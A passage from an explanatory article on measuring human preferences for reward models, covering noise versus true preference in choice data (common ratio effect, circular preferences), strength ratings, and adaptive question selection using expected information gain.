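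An assistant in conversation has even less information for interpreting a response time. A user who takes a minute to answer a question about what she wants may be torn between the options, or she may be busy cooking. The assistant sees only one delay and has no comparable answers to judge it against.

### Asking people how strong their preference is

A developer can instead ask the rater whether T is slightly or much better. This takes an extra click, but reading speed and interruptions don't directly affect the answer. The repeated judgements of chatbot replies suggest that such ratings contain some information about how strong a preference is.

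The benefit for reward models is less certain. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref's labels of "slight" and "clear" preferences in place of response times. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, rose by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Their method learns about strength only by pairing an annotator's "slight" preferences with the same annotator's "clear" ones, and a third of the comparisons could not be paired this way. The gain may therefore be small because of the method as much as the labels.

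Agreement between annotators worked better, raising accuracy by 3.0 points. But it is expensive, because each comparison needed judgements from four people. The Bradley-Terry model in the test used only one of the four, so some of the gain may come from the extra judgements. The agreement score also gave a clear preference twice the weight of a slight one, so it included how strong the annotators said their preferences were. Agreement can also be high when everyone has the same weak preference, or low when people have strong preferences in opposite directions.

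Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer can provide information that their choices and response times don't. Suppose two answers about bread are identical except that one misspells "yeast". A rater would immediately pick the correct spelling every time, so her choices and speed both suggest a strong preference. But if asked, she would say that the difference hardly matters. A developer should therefore ask "How much better is it?" rather than "How sure are you?", because the rater is completely sure which answer is better even though she barely cares about the difference.

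As with other ratings, people may use the scale differently, so comparing ratings from the same person is safer. Ratings of strength also don't reveal whether the form of the question distorted a choice, as the preference reversals of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students showed.

A developer can test both signals before using them in training by asking raters some questions more than once. Among comparisons of similar length, a rater should repeat her choice most often on those she decided quickly or called "much better". If the true rates of repetition were 74% and 59%, the figures for "much better" and "slightly better" in the chatbot study, the developer would need about 80 repeats of each kind for the gap to be twice its standard error. Few raters will answer that many repeats, so the developer would have to sort each rater's answers separately and then combine the results. If fast answers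 are no more repeatable than slow ones, the developer should leave response times out of the reward model.

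## Telling a systematic preference from a pattern made by noise

Suppose 77% of raters pick the thorough answer T over the short answer S on a computer, but only 57% do so on a phone. Among raters who use both devices, 33% pick T on the computer and S on the phone, while 13% do the reverse. These figures could mean that phones make some people prefer short answers, but they would also appear if nobody's preference changed and small screens only made judgements noisier. Economists have argued for decades about a similar pattern in choices between gambles, and the tests they developed can be used on raters too.

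### The common ratio effect

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. They also asked about a second choice with both chances divided by four, between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. In the first choice 80% of people took the sure 3,000, but in the second 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. Economists call this switch the common ratio effect.

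Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, rules out such a switch. In this theory a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, she takes the sure sum when

u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000)

and takes the 25% chance of 3,000 when

0.25 u(3,000) > 0.2 u(4,000)

The second condition is the first multiplied by 0.25, so she should choose the safer option in both pairs or in neither.

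*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) covers 143 experimental designs from 39 articles. In 59% of them, significantly more people switched in Kahneman and Tversky's direction than in the opposite one. The opposite switch was more common in 10%, and the rest showed no clear difference.

### How noise alone can produce the effect

Suppose a person follows expected utility theory and prefers the sure 3,000 by 1.2 units of noise. Cutting both chances to a quarter also cuts the utility difference to a quarter, or 0.3. If the noise stays the same size, the probability that she chooses the safer option falls from F(1.2), or 77%, to F(0.3), or 57%. If her two choices are independent, she gives each pair of answers this often:

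| | Then picks the 25% chance of 3,000 | Then picks the 20% chance of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First picks the sure 3,000 | 44% | 33% |
| First picks the 80% chance of 4,000 | 13% | 10% |

The common ratio pattern occurs in 33% of cases and its mirror image in 13%, although she prefers the safer option in both pairs. Noise can produce this imbalance without favouring either option, as long as it causes more errors in the second pair, where the options are closer in utility. Graham Loomes made this argument in 2005.

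If she preferred the riskier option by 1.2 instead, the two percentages would swap and she would seem to show the reverse effect. The experimenter's choice of prizes can therefore determine which effect appears. Researchers have mostly used prizes that lead the majority to take the safer option in the first pair, and with such prizes noise makes the common ratio effect appear more often than its reverse.

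The argument depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose she always follows expected utility theory exactly, but her tolerance for risk varies between occasions. Any given level of tolerance would lead her to the same choice in both pairs, so she would choose the safer option 77% of the time in each. The two kinds of switch would then be equally common, each occurring 18% of the time.

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) call a comparison of the two choice rates the weak paired choice test. It is a fair test of expected utility if noise comes from changing tastes, but not if noise is added to the utility of each gamble. They consider changing tastes the better model, partly because added noise can make a person choose a gamble that is worse in every respect. However, in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common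 Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) found that noise affected choices more in the second pair than in the first, a difference that makes the weak test misleading.

### Asking for amounts of money instead

An earlier study, *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024), asked 900 people to state the amounts of money that would make two options equally good. In one pair of questions, a participant gave the sure sum she valued as much as an 80% chance of $30, and the sum that would make a 20% chance of receiving it as good as a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, the two sums should be equal. Someone with a real common ratio preference would give a larger sum in the second question, because the safer option no longer has the appeal of certainty.

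McGranaghan and colleagues report averages of $19.54 and $20.55 in an appendix to a 2022 version of the study. They tried fifteen combinations of chances, and the second sum was higher on average in only three, by about a dollar at most. When they fitted prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, to the participants' first valuations, it predicted increases of $3 to $9.

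The study concludes that there is no systematic common ratio preference, but it did find effects in some conditions. In another version of the task, the researchers fixed the safe sum and asked how large the risky prize would have to be. When an 80% chance was cut to a fifth of its value, 174 of 298 participants gave answers in the direction of the common ratio effect and 79 in the opposite direction. When a 20% chance was cut to a fifth of its value, the opposite direction was more common, by 151 to 94.

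The same participants also made ordinary choices, which the researchers used to look for noise. They compared each safe sum on offer with the midpoint of the two sums the participant had named. Without noise, the common ratio pattern should be as common just above this midpoint as just below it, provided the strength of people's common ratio preferences is unrelated to the midpoint. Noise would make the common ratio pattern more common above the midpoint and the reverse pattern more common below it. The choices matched the prediction for noise, which is good evidence that noise creates at least part of the effect.

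### Problems with valuations

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that noise can distort valuations too. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount of money, and a gamble is worth $16 to her, a utility of 4. If a random error raises or lowers that utility by 1, she names $25 or $9, an average of $17. Now suppose the chances of winning the gamble and of receiving the amount she names are both cut to a quarter. The same error then shifts the utility of the amount she names by 4 instead of 1. She names $64 or $0, an average of $32, and seems to have a common ratio preference.

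This bias would have made the effect easier to find, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found so little of it in their first task. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that noise of other relative sizes can push the averages in either direction unless people are exactly risk-neutral.

McGranaghan and colleagues had recognised this problem and also counted how many people named a larger sum in the second question. This sign test can also fail. For example, on three equally likely occasions a person might name $15, $16 and $17 in the first question, and $16, $18 and $14 in the second. Both sets of answers are symmetric around $16, yet the second answer is higher on two occasions out of three. This can happen only if the errors in the two answers are related in an odd way, so the example doesn't show that the test failed when they used it.

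The lists of amounts on the screen may also have influenced people's answers. On average, participants valued a 10% chance of $30 at about $7 to $9, although its expected value is only $3. Some researchers argue that such lists draw answers towards the middle of the list. McGranaghan and colleagues reply that the same list appears in both questions, so the distortion may cancel when they subtract one answer from the other.

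### Does the majority change sides?

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a strong paired choice test, which rejects expected utility only if the majority chooses the safer option in one pair and the riskier option in the other. In the noise example, 77% choose the safer option in the first pair and 57% in the second, so the test correctly does not reject expected utility. If the noise is symmetric, shrinking a utility difference can move a choice rate toward one half but not past it.

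By this test, 41% of the 143 designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse, counting any change of majority, however narrow. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, both figures are 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid suggest that many of the gambles in that study were too unequal for a majority to change sides. They simulated a person with prospect-theory preferences facing 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances, and she switched in only 10.5% of them. This could explain why the effect was rare in the data, but not why the reverse was equally common, since the simulated person never showed the reverse.

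The strong test works for one person who answers many times, or for a group with similar preferences. Most of the 143 designs instead pooled single answers from many people. Suppose 60% of them prefer the safer option by 2 units of noise and 40% prefer the riskier one by 8. In the first pair, 53% choose the safer option. Cutting the chances to a quarter shrinks the differences to 0.5 and 2 units. The share choosing the safer option then falls to 42%, so the majority choice reverses even though nobody's preference has changed.

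McGranaghan and colleagues show that noise of this kind can reduce the share of people choosing the safer option by at most half. This assumes that each person picks her favourite at least half the time, and that noise affects the second choice she makes at least as much as the first. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment the share fell from 80% to 35%, slightly below the limit of 40%, but with about a hundred participants the difference could be chance.

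Without the restriction on the second choice, noise could explain even more of the published results. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test allowing for that much noise would almost never detect a real effect. In 10,000 simulated experiments on people with prospect-theory preferences, such a test rejected expected utility 3 times, while the strong test rejected it 9,727 times.

### Testing each person separately

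In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues avoided pooling by asking each of 115 people to make every choice 11 times. They then applied the response-time theorem, which can reveal a person's preference without assuming that noise is symmetric. In one set of gambles, participants chose between 16 Swiss francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21 francs, and between a 25% chance of 16 francs and a 20% chance of 21 francs.

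The theorem's condition established a preference in 89% of cases. The table covers participants for whom it did so in both pairs.

| Set of gambles | Participants | Preferred the riskier option in the first pair | Preferred it after the chances were cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 94 | 9% | 61% |
| II | 95 | 12% | 65% |
| III | 97 | 14% | 52% |

In the first set, at least 49 people must have switched in the direction of the common ratio effect. The method is also stricter than counting majorities. One participant chose the riskier option 6 times out of 11 after the cut, but the researchers did not count this as a switch because the response times did not satisfy the condition.

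Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that noise cannot explain these preferences. That would follow if they knew each person's choice rates and response times exactly, but they estimated both from 11 answers. The person in the noise example, who picks the safer option 57% of the time in the second pair, would have a 31% chance of picking the riskier one in most of 11 trials. The response-time condition would screen out some, but not all, of these false switches. But 31% is well below the 52–65% in the table, so chance probably accounts for only part of the result.

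Some people may also vary their answers on purpose, because they prefer a mixture of two gambles to either one alone. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment designed to separate this motive from noise. Fewer than 15% of observations fitted a real preference for mixtures, while about 75% fitted noisy choice. A rater who alternates between choosing long and short answers might want variety, but noise is the more likely explanation unless she says she wants variety.

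### What remains in dispute

| Test | What it compares | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak paired choice | How often people choose the safer option in each pair | Cutting the chances does not change how often noise alters a choice | Effect in 59% of 143 designs, reverse in 10% |
| Strong paired choice | Which option the majority chooses in each pair | Noise is symmetric, and the people pooled have similar preferences | Effect in 41% of the same designs, reverse in 7% |
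| Paired valuations | Sums of money that people name | Errors have the same average in both questions, or are jointly symmetric | No systematic preference among 900 people |
| Response times | Each person's repeated choices and their speed | People decide faster when the momentary difference is larger, and 11 answers are enough | A large share of 115 people switch |

The newer experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues narrows the disagreement. They collected valuations and choices from 2,102 people, using 20 combinations of chances. Both kinds of answer showed a common ratio effect near Kahneman and Tversky's original values. The effect shrank as the chances were cut less, and disappeared when they were cut by only a half or a fifth. About a third of the 143 designs had used exactly the original values, so the older literature made the effect look more general than it is.

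So the researchers now agree that people show the effect in some gambles. They still disagree about how widely it holds and how much of the older evidence came from noise. Berman, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *Expanding Common-Ratio and Common-Consequence Comparisons*, have registered an experiment that covers a wider range of gambles.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Noise can also make a person's preferences look circular. Suppose a rater picks T over S, S over a medium-length answer M, and M over T. Economists call such choices intransitive. No set of scores can put each answer above the one it beat. So if these choices reflected her real preferences, a reward model that gives each answer a single score could not represent them.

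But a circle is weak evidence when she has answered each question only once. If T is better than S by half a unit of noise and S is better than M by the same amount, her answers will form a circle 21% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. If all three are equally good, the figure is 25%. Under the model, circles in the two possible directions are equally common, however far apart T, S and M are in value. A large excess in one direction therefore suggests that something besides this kind of noise is affecting her answers.

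In 1969 Tversky tried to produce circular preferences that ran in one direction. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Participants saw the chances as shaded parts of a disc, without numbers. Tversky expected them to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the first and last gambles and choose the better chance. He selected eight students who had shown signs of this in a preliminary session, and each compared every pair 20 times. For most of them, the gambles they chose more often in each pair formed the circular pattern.

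Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this conclusion in 2011. They pointed out that a person's majority choices can form a circle even if her preferences never do. Suppose the rater's ranking is T, S, M on a third of days, S, M, T on another third, and M, T, S on the rest. Her preferences are consistent on any given day, but over many days she picks T over S, S over M, and M over T, each 67% of the time.

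Changing rankings can explain only some circular patterns. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in the circle, so the three percentages can add up to at most 200. If she picked the circular answer 90% of the time in each pair, the total would be 270, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce. Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests of this kind to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies, and found that many datasets were compatible with consistent preferences.

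The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that choice percentages discard information about which answers a person gives together. A second rater might prefer T over S, S over M and M over T on two thirds of days, and the reverse of all three on the other days. She also produces 67% in every pair, but her preferences are circular every day. A researcher can tell the two raters apart only by looking at all three answers from the same session.

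Birnbaum's true-and-error model is used to tell a systematic preference from a pattern made by noise. It assumes that a person has one true preference between the options in each pair during a session and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake. Each question has its own error rate e, which the researcher estimates by asking the question twice in the session.

For the common ratio effect, let A and B be the safer and riskier options in the first pair, and C and D those in the second. If q is the share of people with each true pattern, the share who answer A and D is

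P(AD) = (1 − e₁)[q_AC e₂ + q_AD (1 − e₂)] + e₁[q_BC e₂ + q_BD (1 − e₂)]

In the noise example, everyone truly prefers A and C, and the error rates are 23% and 43%. The formula gives a rate of 0.77 × 0.43, or 33%, for one kind of switch, even though no one truly switches. Clayton and colleagues' correction for surveys uses one error rate for all pairs, so it could not explain the imbalance between the two kinds of switch by error alone. The model works poorly when an error rate is close to one half, because it is then hard to tell from the answers which option people prefer.

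Studies using this model have generally found that few people truly have circular preferences over gambles like Tversky's. But Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2022), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, applied the response-time theorem to risky choices and found violations of transitivity that they do not attribute to noise. The theorem's condition failed in 43% of cases in one of their datasets and 23% in the other, so the theorem could not settle every choice.

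### Checking reversals and circles in rater data

A developer who finds a reversal between two settings, or a circle among three answers, can check it as follows.

1. **Calculate what noise would produce.** Fit one utility difference to both settings, but let the noise scale differ between them, and include terms for order and lapses. In the phone example, a noise scale four times as large on phones fits the figures without any change of preference. For circles, count how many the fitted model predicts and compare the two directions.

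2. **Look for changes of majority within raters.** A drop from 77% to 57% is no evidence that a preference has reversed. A drop from 53% to 42% is not enough either if it comes from pooling different people, so the developer should check it separately for raters with similar preferences, or for single raters who have answered many times.

3. **Ask the whole set of questions again.** Raters should answer both questions of a reversal, or all three of a circle, twice in the same session, with the order of the answers balanced. The developer should include raters who did not show the pattern the first time, because selecting only those who did would also select people who happened to make the right errors. In the phone example, noise would lead only 11% of raters to switch from T to S both times. If the 33% who switched at first all had real and stable preferences, 33% would do so. Fifty raters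 would usually be enough to distinguish these extremes, but not to detect a real switch in a few percent of people.

4. **Estimate the true patterns.** The true-and-error model can use these repeats to estimate how many raters really switch or have circular preferences. If a model in which nobody does fits about as well, the developer should keep a single preference and correct for the noise.

5. **Find out what caused a pattern that remains.** If raters really do prefer short answers on phones, the reward model needs to know which device the reader is using. A real circle may arise because raters judge different pairs by different features, such as tone when two answers are equally accurate and accuracy when they are not. Asking about each feature separately would test this explanation.

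If raters' preferences really are circular, training on them without these checks would hide the circle. For example, if raters pick answer T over S, S over M, and M over T, each 90% of the time, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, as if the raters had no preference in any pair.

If an assistant has only three answers from a user, and she chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, she most likely values at least two of the options about equally. The assistant would do better to ask which difference between the options matters to her than to infer a ranking.

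## Choosing each question from the answers so far

An assistant that can ask a user only a few questions will learn more if it chooses each one based on her earlier answers. If she has twice picked a short response over a long one, she will probably do so again, so a third question of the same kind would reveal little. Psychologists and economists call this way of choosing questions adaptive design, and machine-learning researchers call it active learning.

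### Staircases

The simplest adaptive method is the staircase. Suppose an experimenter wants to know what sum today a person values as much as $100 in a month. The experimenter offers a sum today, lowers it by $5 each time the person takes it, and raises it by $5 each time they choose to wait. The offer tends to fall when the person is more likely to take it and rise when they are more likely to wait, so it drifts towards the sum they would take half the time. If the noise in their choices is symmetric, they value that sum as much as the $100.

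A staircase can also target other points on the curve. If the experimenter lowers the offer only after she takes it twice in a row, and raises it whenever she refuses, the staircase settles where those two outcomes are equally likely. When she takes an offer with probability p, she takes it twice in a row with probability p², so the staircase settles where p² = ½, or p = 0.707. The opposite rule, which raises the offer only after two refusals in a row and lowers it whenever she accepts, settles at 0.293. Under the logistic curve, the offers at these two points differ by 2 ln(0.707/0.293), or 1.76, times her noise scale. If the offers are $88 and $79, her noise scale is about $5.10 and she is indifferent at $83.50.

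Lapses that favour neither option leave the 50% point where it is, but framing that favours one option moves it. If listing today's money first adds b to its appeal, the staircase settles where D + b = 0, at a sum that is worth less to her than the $100. Asking more questions doesn't correct this error, and it makes the wrong sum look more certain.

Small steps are slow, so surveys often halve the remaining range after each answer. Armin Falk and colleagues did this in the Global Preference Survey, which asked roughly 80,000 people in 76 countries five questions about patience and five about risk. Five answers sort a person into one of 32 groups. But a mistake on the first question puts the person in the wrong half of the range, and later answers cannot correct this.

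People can also exploit the procedure by refusing sums they would otherwise accept, once they notice that refusing an offer raises the next one. Experimenters can remove this incentive by drawing the choice that counts for payment from a fixed list before the session starts, then giving each participant whichever option their answers suggest they prefer.

### Bayesian methods and expected information gain

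In 1983 Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli introduced QUEST, which assigns a probability to every possible threshold and updates these probabilities after each answer. It then presents the next stimulus at the most probable threshold. A mistaken answer only shifts the probabilities, so later answers can correct it. QUEST requires the experimenter to fix the slope of the psychometric function in advance. The Psi method, which Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler published in 1999, estimates the threshold and slope together, and picks the stimulus that should most reduce uncertainty about them. Economists have applied the same idea in a method called DOSE, which offers people the choice between gambles that should reveal the most about their attitudes to risk and loss.

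The usual measure of what a question should reveal is its expected information gain. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, define it as the average drop in the entropy of the unknown quantity, where entropy measures uncertainty. An equivalent formula is easier to calculate:

expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, once her preference is known)

For a choice between two options, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 bits when the answer is certain.

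Suppose the assistant considers it equally likely that T is better than S for a user by 0, 2 or 4 units of noise. It can ask her to choose between T and S, or between T and a version of S with an extra example worth 2 units to her.

| Question | Chance of picking T if its advantage over S is 0, 2 or 4 | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once her preference is known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
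| T or S | 50%, 88%, 98% | 0.746 | 0.552 | 0.194 bits |
| T or improved S | 12%, 50%, 88% | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.315 bits |

The comparison with the improved S should reveal about 60% more, because the assistant expects it to be close. If she picks T, the probabilities of the three advantages change from one third each to 8%, 33% and 59%.

A question can have an unpredictable answer and still be useless. If the assistant showed its user two identical answers, her choice would have 1 bit of entropy, but she would be guessing, so the information gain would be zero. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that identical options score highest on volume removal, a popular older rule for choosing a robot's questions. They argue that the rule had worked in practice only because search programs usually failed to find its highest-scoring question. In a milder example, a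 robot that knows only that its user wants a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second asks her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which are hard for her to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues recommend expected information gain instead, because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty about her answer.

### Different targets need different questions

The most informative question depends on what the questioner wants to estimate. Fisher information measures how precisely one answer determines a quantity. For a choice probability P, it is the square of the rate at which P changes with that quantity, divided by P(1 − P). The table assumes a noise scale of 1 and a 10% lapse rate. Figures are comparable only within a column, because the two kinds of information have different units.

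| Utility difference | Picks the better answer | Information about the utility difference | Information about the lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 95% | 0.0001 | 5.0 |

Very easy pairs of answers help us estimate how often a rater lapses, but we learn almost nothing else from them. Pairs of equally good answers don't help with this estimate, because the rater picks each answer half the time whether or not she reads them.

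Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on simulated observers, using a neural network that they trained to choose questions and update its estimates almost instantly. When they set it to estimate an observer's threshold and slope, it chose stimuli near the threshold and did about as well as established methods. When they set it to estimate guess and lapse rates, it chose extremely easy stimuli and did much better than QUEST+, a later version of QUEST that targets every parameter at once, because QUEST+ concentrated on the threshold and slope. A version of the Psi method that can focus on chosen parameters also did better than QUEST+.

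A system that selects only informative comparisons between answers will therefore rarely ask the easy questions needed to estimate lapses, so the developer has to add them.

### Efficient designs for choice experiments

Choice experiments usually vary several features at once, and researchers often choose all the questions in advance. If one option has x more of a feature than the other, and a person chooses it with probability p, a single answer gives p(1 − p)x² of information about the weight the person puts on that feature. If the weight is 1 and the options are otherwise the same, this is greatest at x = 2.4, where the person picks the better option 92% of the time. Smaller differences give less information because the weight has less effect on the choice, and larger ones give less because the choice is more predictable.

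Designers can do better by making large differences cancel out. If T is three steps more accurate, S is three steps shorter, and she cares equally about both features, then p is one half while each x is still large, so her choice reveals a lot about how she trades accuracy against brevity. Joel Huber and Klaus Zwerina showed in 1996 that balancing utilities in this way makes designs more efficient. A D-efficient design applies the idea to a whole set of questions by minimising joint uncertainty about all the weights. Since p depends on the weights, the designer needs rough estimates of them before starting.

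These designs waste answers if the developer only needs to know which option in each pair is better. Suppose one pair has an estimated utility difference of 2, give or take 1.5, and another has 0.2, give or take 0.6. A rule that reduces the widest uncertainty would ask about the first pair, although its better option is already known. The method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) instead picks the pair whose range extends furthest past zero on its shorter side, which here is the second. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, only one pair is close. If there are ten pairs and the close one differs by a tenth as much as the others, the standard approach needs on the order of 1,000 answers and the paper's method about 110. The proofs assume that the choice model is correct.

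### Where a frame does most damage

That assumption matters most for the close pairs that adaptive methods favour. Without lapses, the probability of picking T is p = F((D + b f)/s), so

change in p per unit of D = p(1 − p)/s

change in p per unit of b = f p(1 − p)/s

Since f is +1 or −1, the two are equal apart from their sign. An answer therefore depends most on the frame in the same comparisons where it depends most on the preference. If s is 1, a push of half a unit moves the choice rate by 12 percentage points when T and S are equally good, by 4 points when T is better by 2, and by 0.1 points when T is better by 6.

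The push shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every pair, so it distorts each estimated utility difference equally. But it reverses a ranking only if the true difference is smaller than the push. Suppose utility differences are spread evenly between −5 and 5, and the model omits a frame that always favours T by half a unit. The frame reverses the ranking of 5% of randomly chosen pairs, but 25% of pairs with differences between −1 and 1.

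The system can also make the problem worse by how it orders the answers. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the system always shows the current leader first. With b = 0.5, raters pick the leader 62% of the time. The fitted gap then settles at half a unit in favour of whichever answer happened to lead early.

Training can still improve a model when the answers to close comparisons are reversed. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026) uses choices between labelled images to improve a model that identifies objects. People disagreed with the measured best option on 16% of hard pairs. When the researchers reversed every simulated choice below a certain margin, the model still scored 42.4, compared with 35.3 before training. Confusing two nearly equal options probably does such a model little harm, but it matters more when the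 goal is to find out which of them a person prefers.

Frames are one example of how the assumed model can be wrong. Adaptive methods collect unrepresentative data, which may bias the estimates unless the model is correct. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) simulated this problem in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* and found that estimates became more biased as the model became less accurate.

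For example, suppose a rater likes moderate detail, and her utilities for five increasing levels of detail are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. A system that assumes she always prefers more detail or always prefers less will tend to ask her to compare the two extremes. She picks each half the time, so the system infers that detail doesn't matter to her, although she would choose the middle level over either extreme 98% of the time.

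### Ways to limit the damage

Asking easy questions helps with both noise and frames. Suppose a user may dislike detail, not care about it, or like it, with utilities of −2, 0 or 2 per step of detail. Asking her to choose between two answers one step apart has an expected information gain of 0.32 bits, while a choice between answers three steps apart has a gain of 0.65 bits. The assistant can't predict her choice in either case, but if she has a preference, she will find the wider comparison much easier. In Bıyık and colleagues' study with a real robot, people said that questions chosen by information gain were easier than those chosen by volume removal.

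Wider differences between the options also reduce a frame's effect on the estimated weight. If a feature has weight w per step and the frame adds a fixed amount b, comparing options x steps apart gives an estimate of w + b/x. With w = 1 and b = 0.5, the estimate is 1.5 at one step and 1.17 at three. However, a system should not ask only about extremes, as the example of the rater who likes moderate detail shows.

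Counterbalancing the order or the wording still works, as long as the version that the system shows doesn't depend on which answer is ahead.

Asking some questions at random can reveal mistakes that the developer did not expect. Suppose the model predicts that raters will pick the longer answer in 70% of 200 random comparisons, but they do so in 60%. The gap is about three standard errors, so the model is probably wrong about something. Random questions are less informative on average than well-chosen ones. If utility differences are spread evenly between −5 and 5, p(1 − p) averages 0.10 for random pairs, compared with 0.25 for a perfectly balanced pair. Perfect selection would therefore yield about 2.5 times as much information per answer as random selection, and choosing one question in five at random would still yield 2.2 times as much.

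The model itself can be made more conservative. Sloman and colleagues found less bias when they assumed that answers were noisier. A standard adaptive method uses its model both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the usual probability formula in both steps with a loss function that can give surprising data less weight. In a simulated search for two signal sources with some corrupted readings, the standard method failed to locate both sources and the new method succeeded. This protects against outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. It would do little against a constant framing effect, because answers that are all shifted the same way don't look like outliers.

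### Choosing comparisons for reward models

Evidence that active selection improves AI training is mixed, and most of it comes from artificial labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 30 language models and compared ways of choosing two answers per question for another language model to judge. It used these judgments to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model. The table shows the gains in benchmark scores.

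| How they chose the pair | Gain for the fine-tuned model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain about which answer would win | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's answer against a small model's, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for fine-tuning and 0.02 for reward models as chance. By this standard, choosing uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning and no better for reward models. Choosing pairs with large gaps was better for both. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen this way produced better models than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large-gap pairs give a less noisy training signal.

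But the last row shows that a better fine-tuned model is not evidence of better preference measurement. The method in that row produced the best fine-tuned model without consulting a judge, by assuming that the large model's answer was better.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that its selection method had no significant advantage over random selection, even though the method also favoured large predicted gaps. Each training cycle took about 20 times as long. The study tested only this one selection method, with AI judges and models of at most 7 billion parameters. The method did help one small model, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed under random selection. The pairs came from the model in training, so the answers probably differed less than those of 30 separate models, which would leave less to gain from selection. If utility differences lie between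 −2 and 2 instead of −5 and 5, perfectly balanced pairs yield only 1.3 times as much information as random ones.

The benefit of active selection can also depend on how a system estimates its own uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Active selection clearly beat random selection with three of them but showed no clear advantage with the other two. One of the three used an ensemble of models. Christiano and colleagues also used an ensemble, but their method sometimes did worse than random selection.

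### Questioning people in real time

Adaptive questioning has worked well with people in tests of knowledge rather than preferences. In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) gave trivia questions to 200 online participants and stopped when no remaining question was expected to reveal enough about a participant's ability. Participants answered 9.9 of the 15 questions on average. In a replay on data from people who had answered all 15, the method kept 96% of the information about their ability with 37% fewer questions, and did better than the same number of random questions. A preference test might eliminate fewer questions, since trivia questions have correct answers and range from very easy to very hard.

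*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) accounts for the chance that people won't answer. Its method estimates how many people would choose each of several products, and scores each possible question by multiplying its expected information gain by the chance of a reply. For example, a ten-option question expected to yield 0.8 bits, which 40% of people answer, scores 0.32. A three-option question expected to yield 0.5 bits, which 90% answer, scores 0.45, so it is the better choice. The method found informative questions more efficiently than a random search, but it was tested only on simulated respondents.

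An assistant also has to consider whether the user wants a question at all. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 people judged 230 chatbot exchanges and most often preferred a direct answer over a follow-up question. They were more open to questions when they wanted advice or help with creative work. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule fits this situation. It gives each question a penalty and stops the questioning when no question is worth more than its penalty.

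The assistant can start with better guesses by using other people's answers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, trained a system to use data from earlier participants but ignore any that conflict with the current person's answers. In simulations, relevant earlier data helped the system learn faster in the early rounds, and when the earlier data were misleading, it did about as well as it did without them. A user with unusual tastes needs this protection because her first few answers may not outweigh the data from other people.

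Language models can also choose questions without calculating information gain, but their choices then reflect their own tendencies. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates how differences in what models seek to find out affect the series of questions they ask. A developer could instead have the language model propose several questions and use a separate calculation to pick one. The developer should check that this calculation does better than a good fixed list of questions. In *TESTBED*, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) compared many adaptive methods on simulated tasks and found that none was best on every task, and that a well-tuned fixed design was surprisingly strong on several popular ones.

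### When the options are generated text

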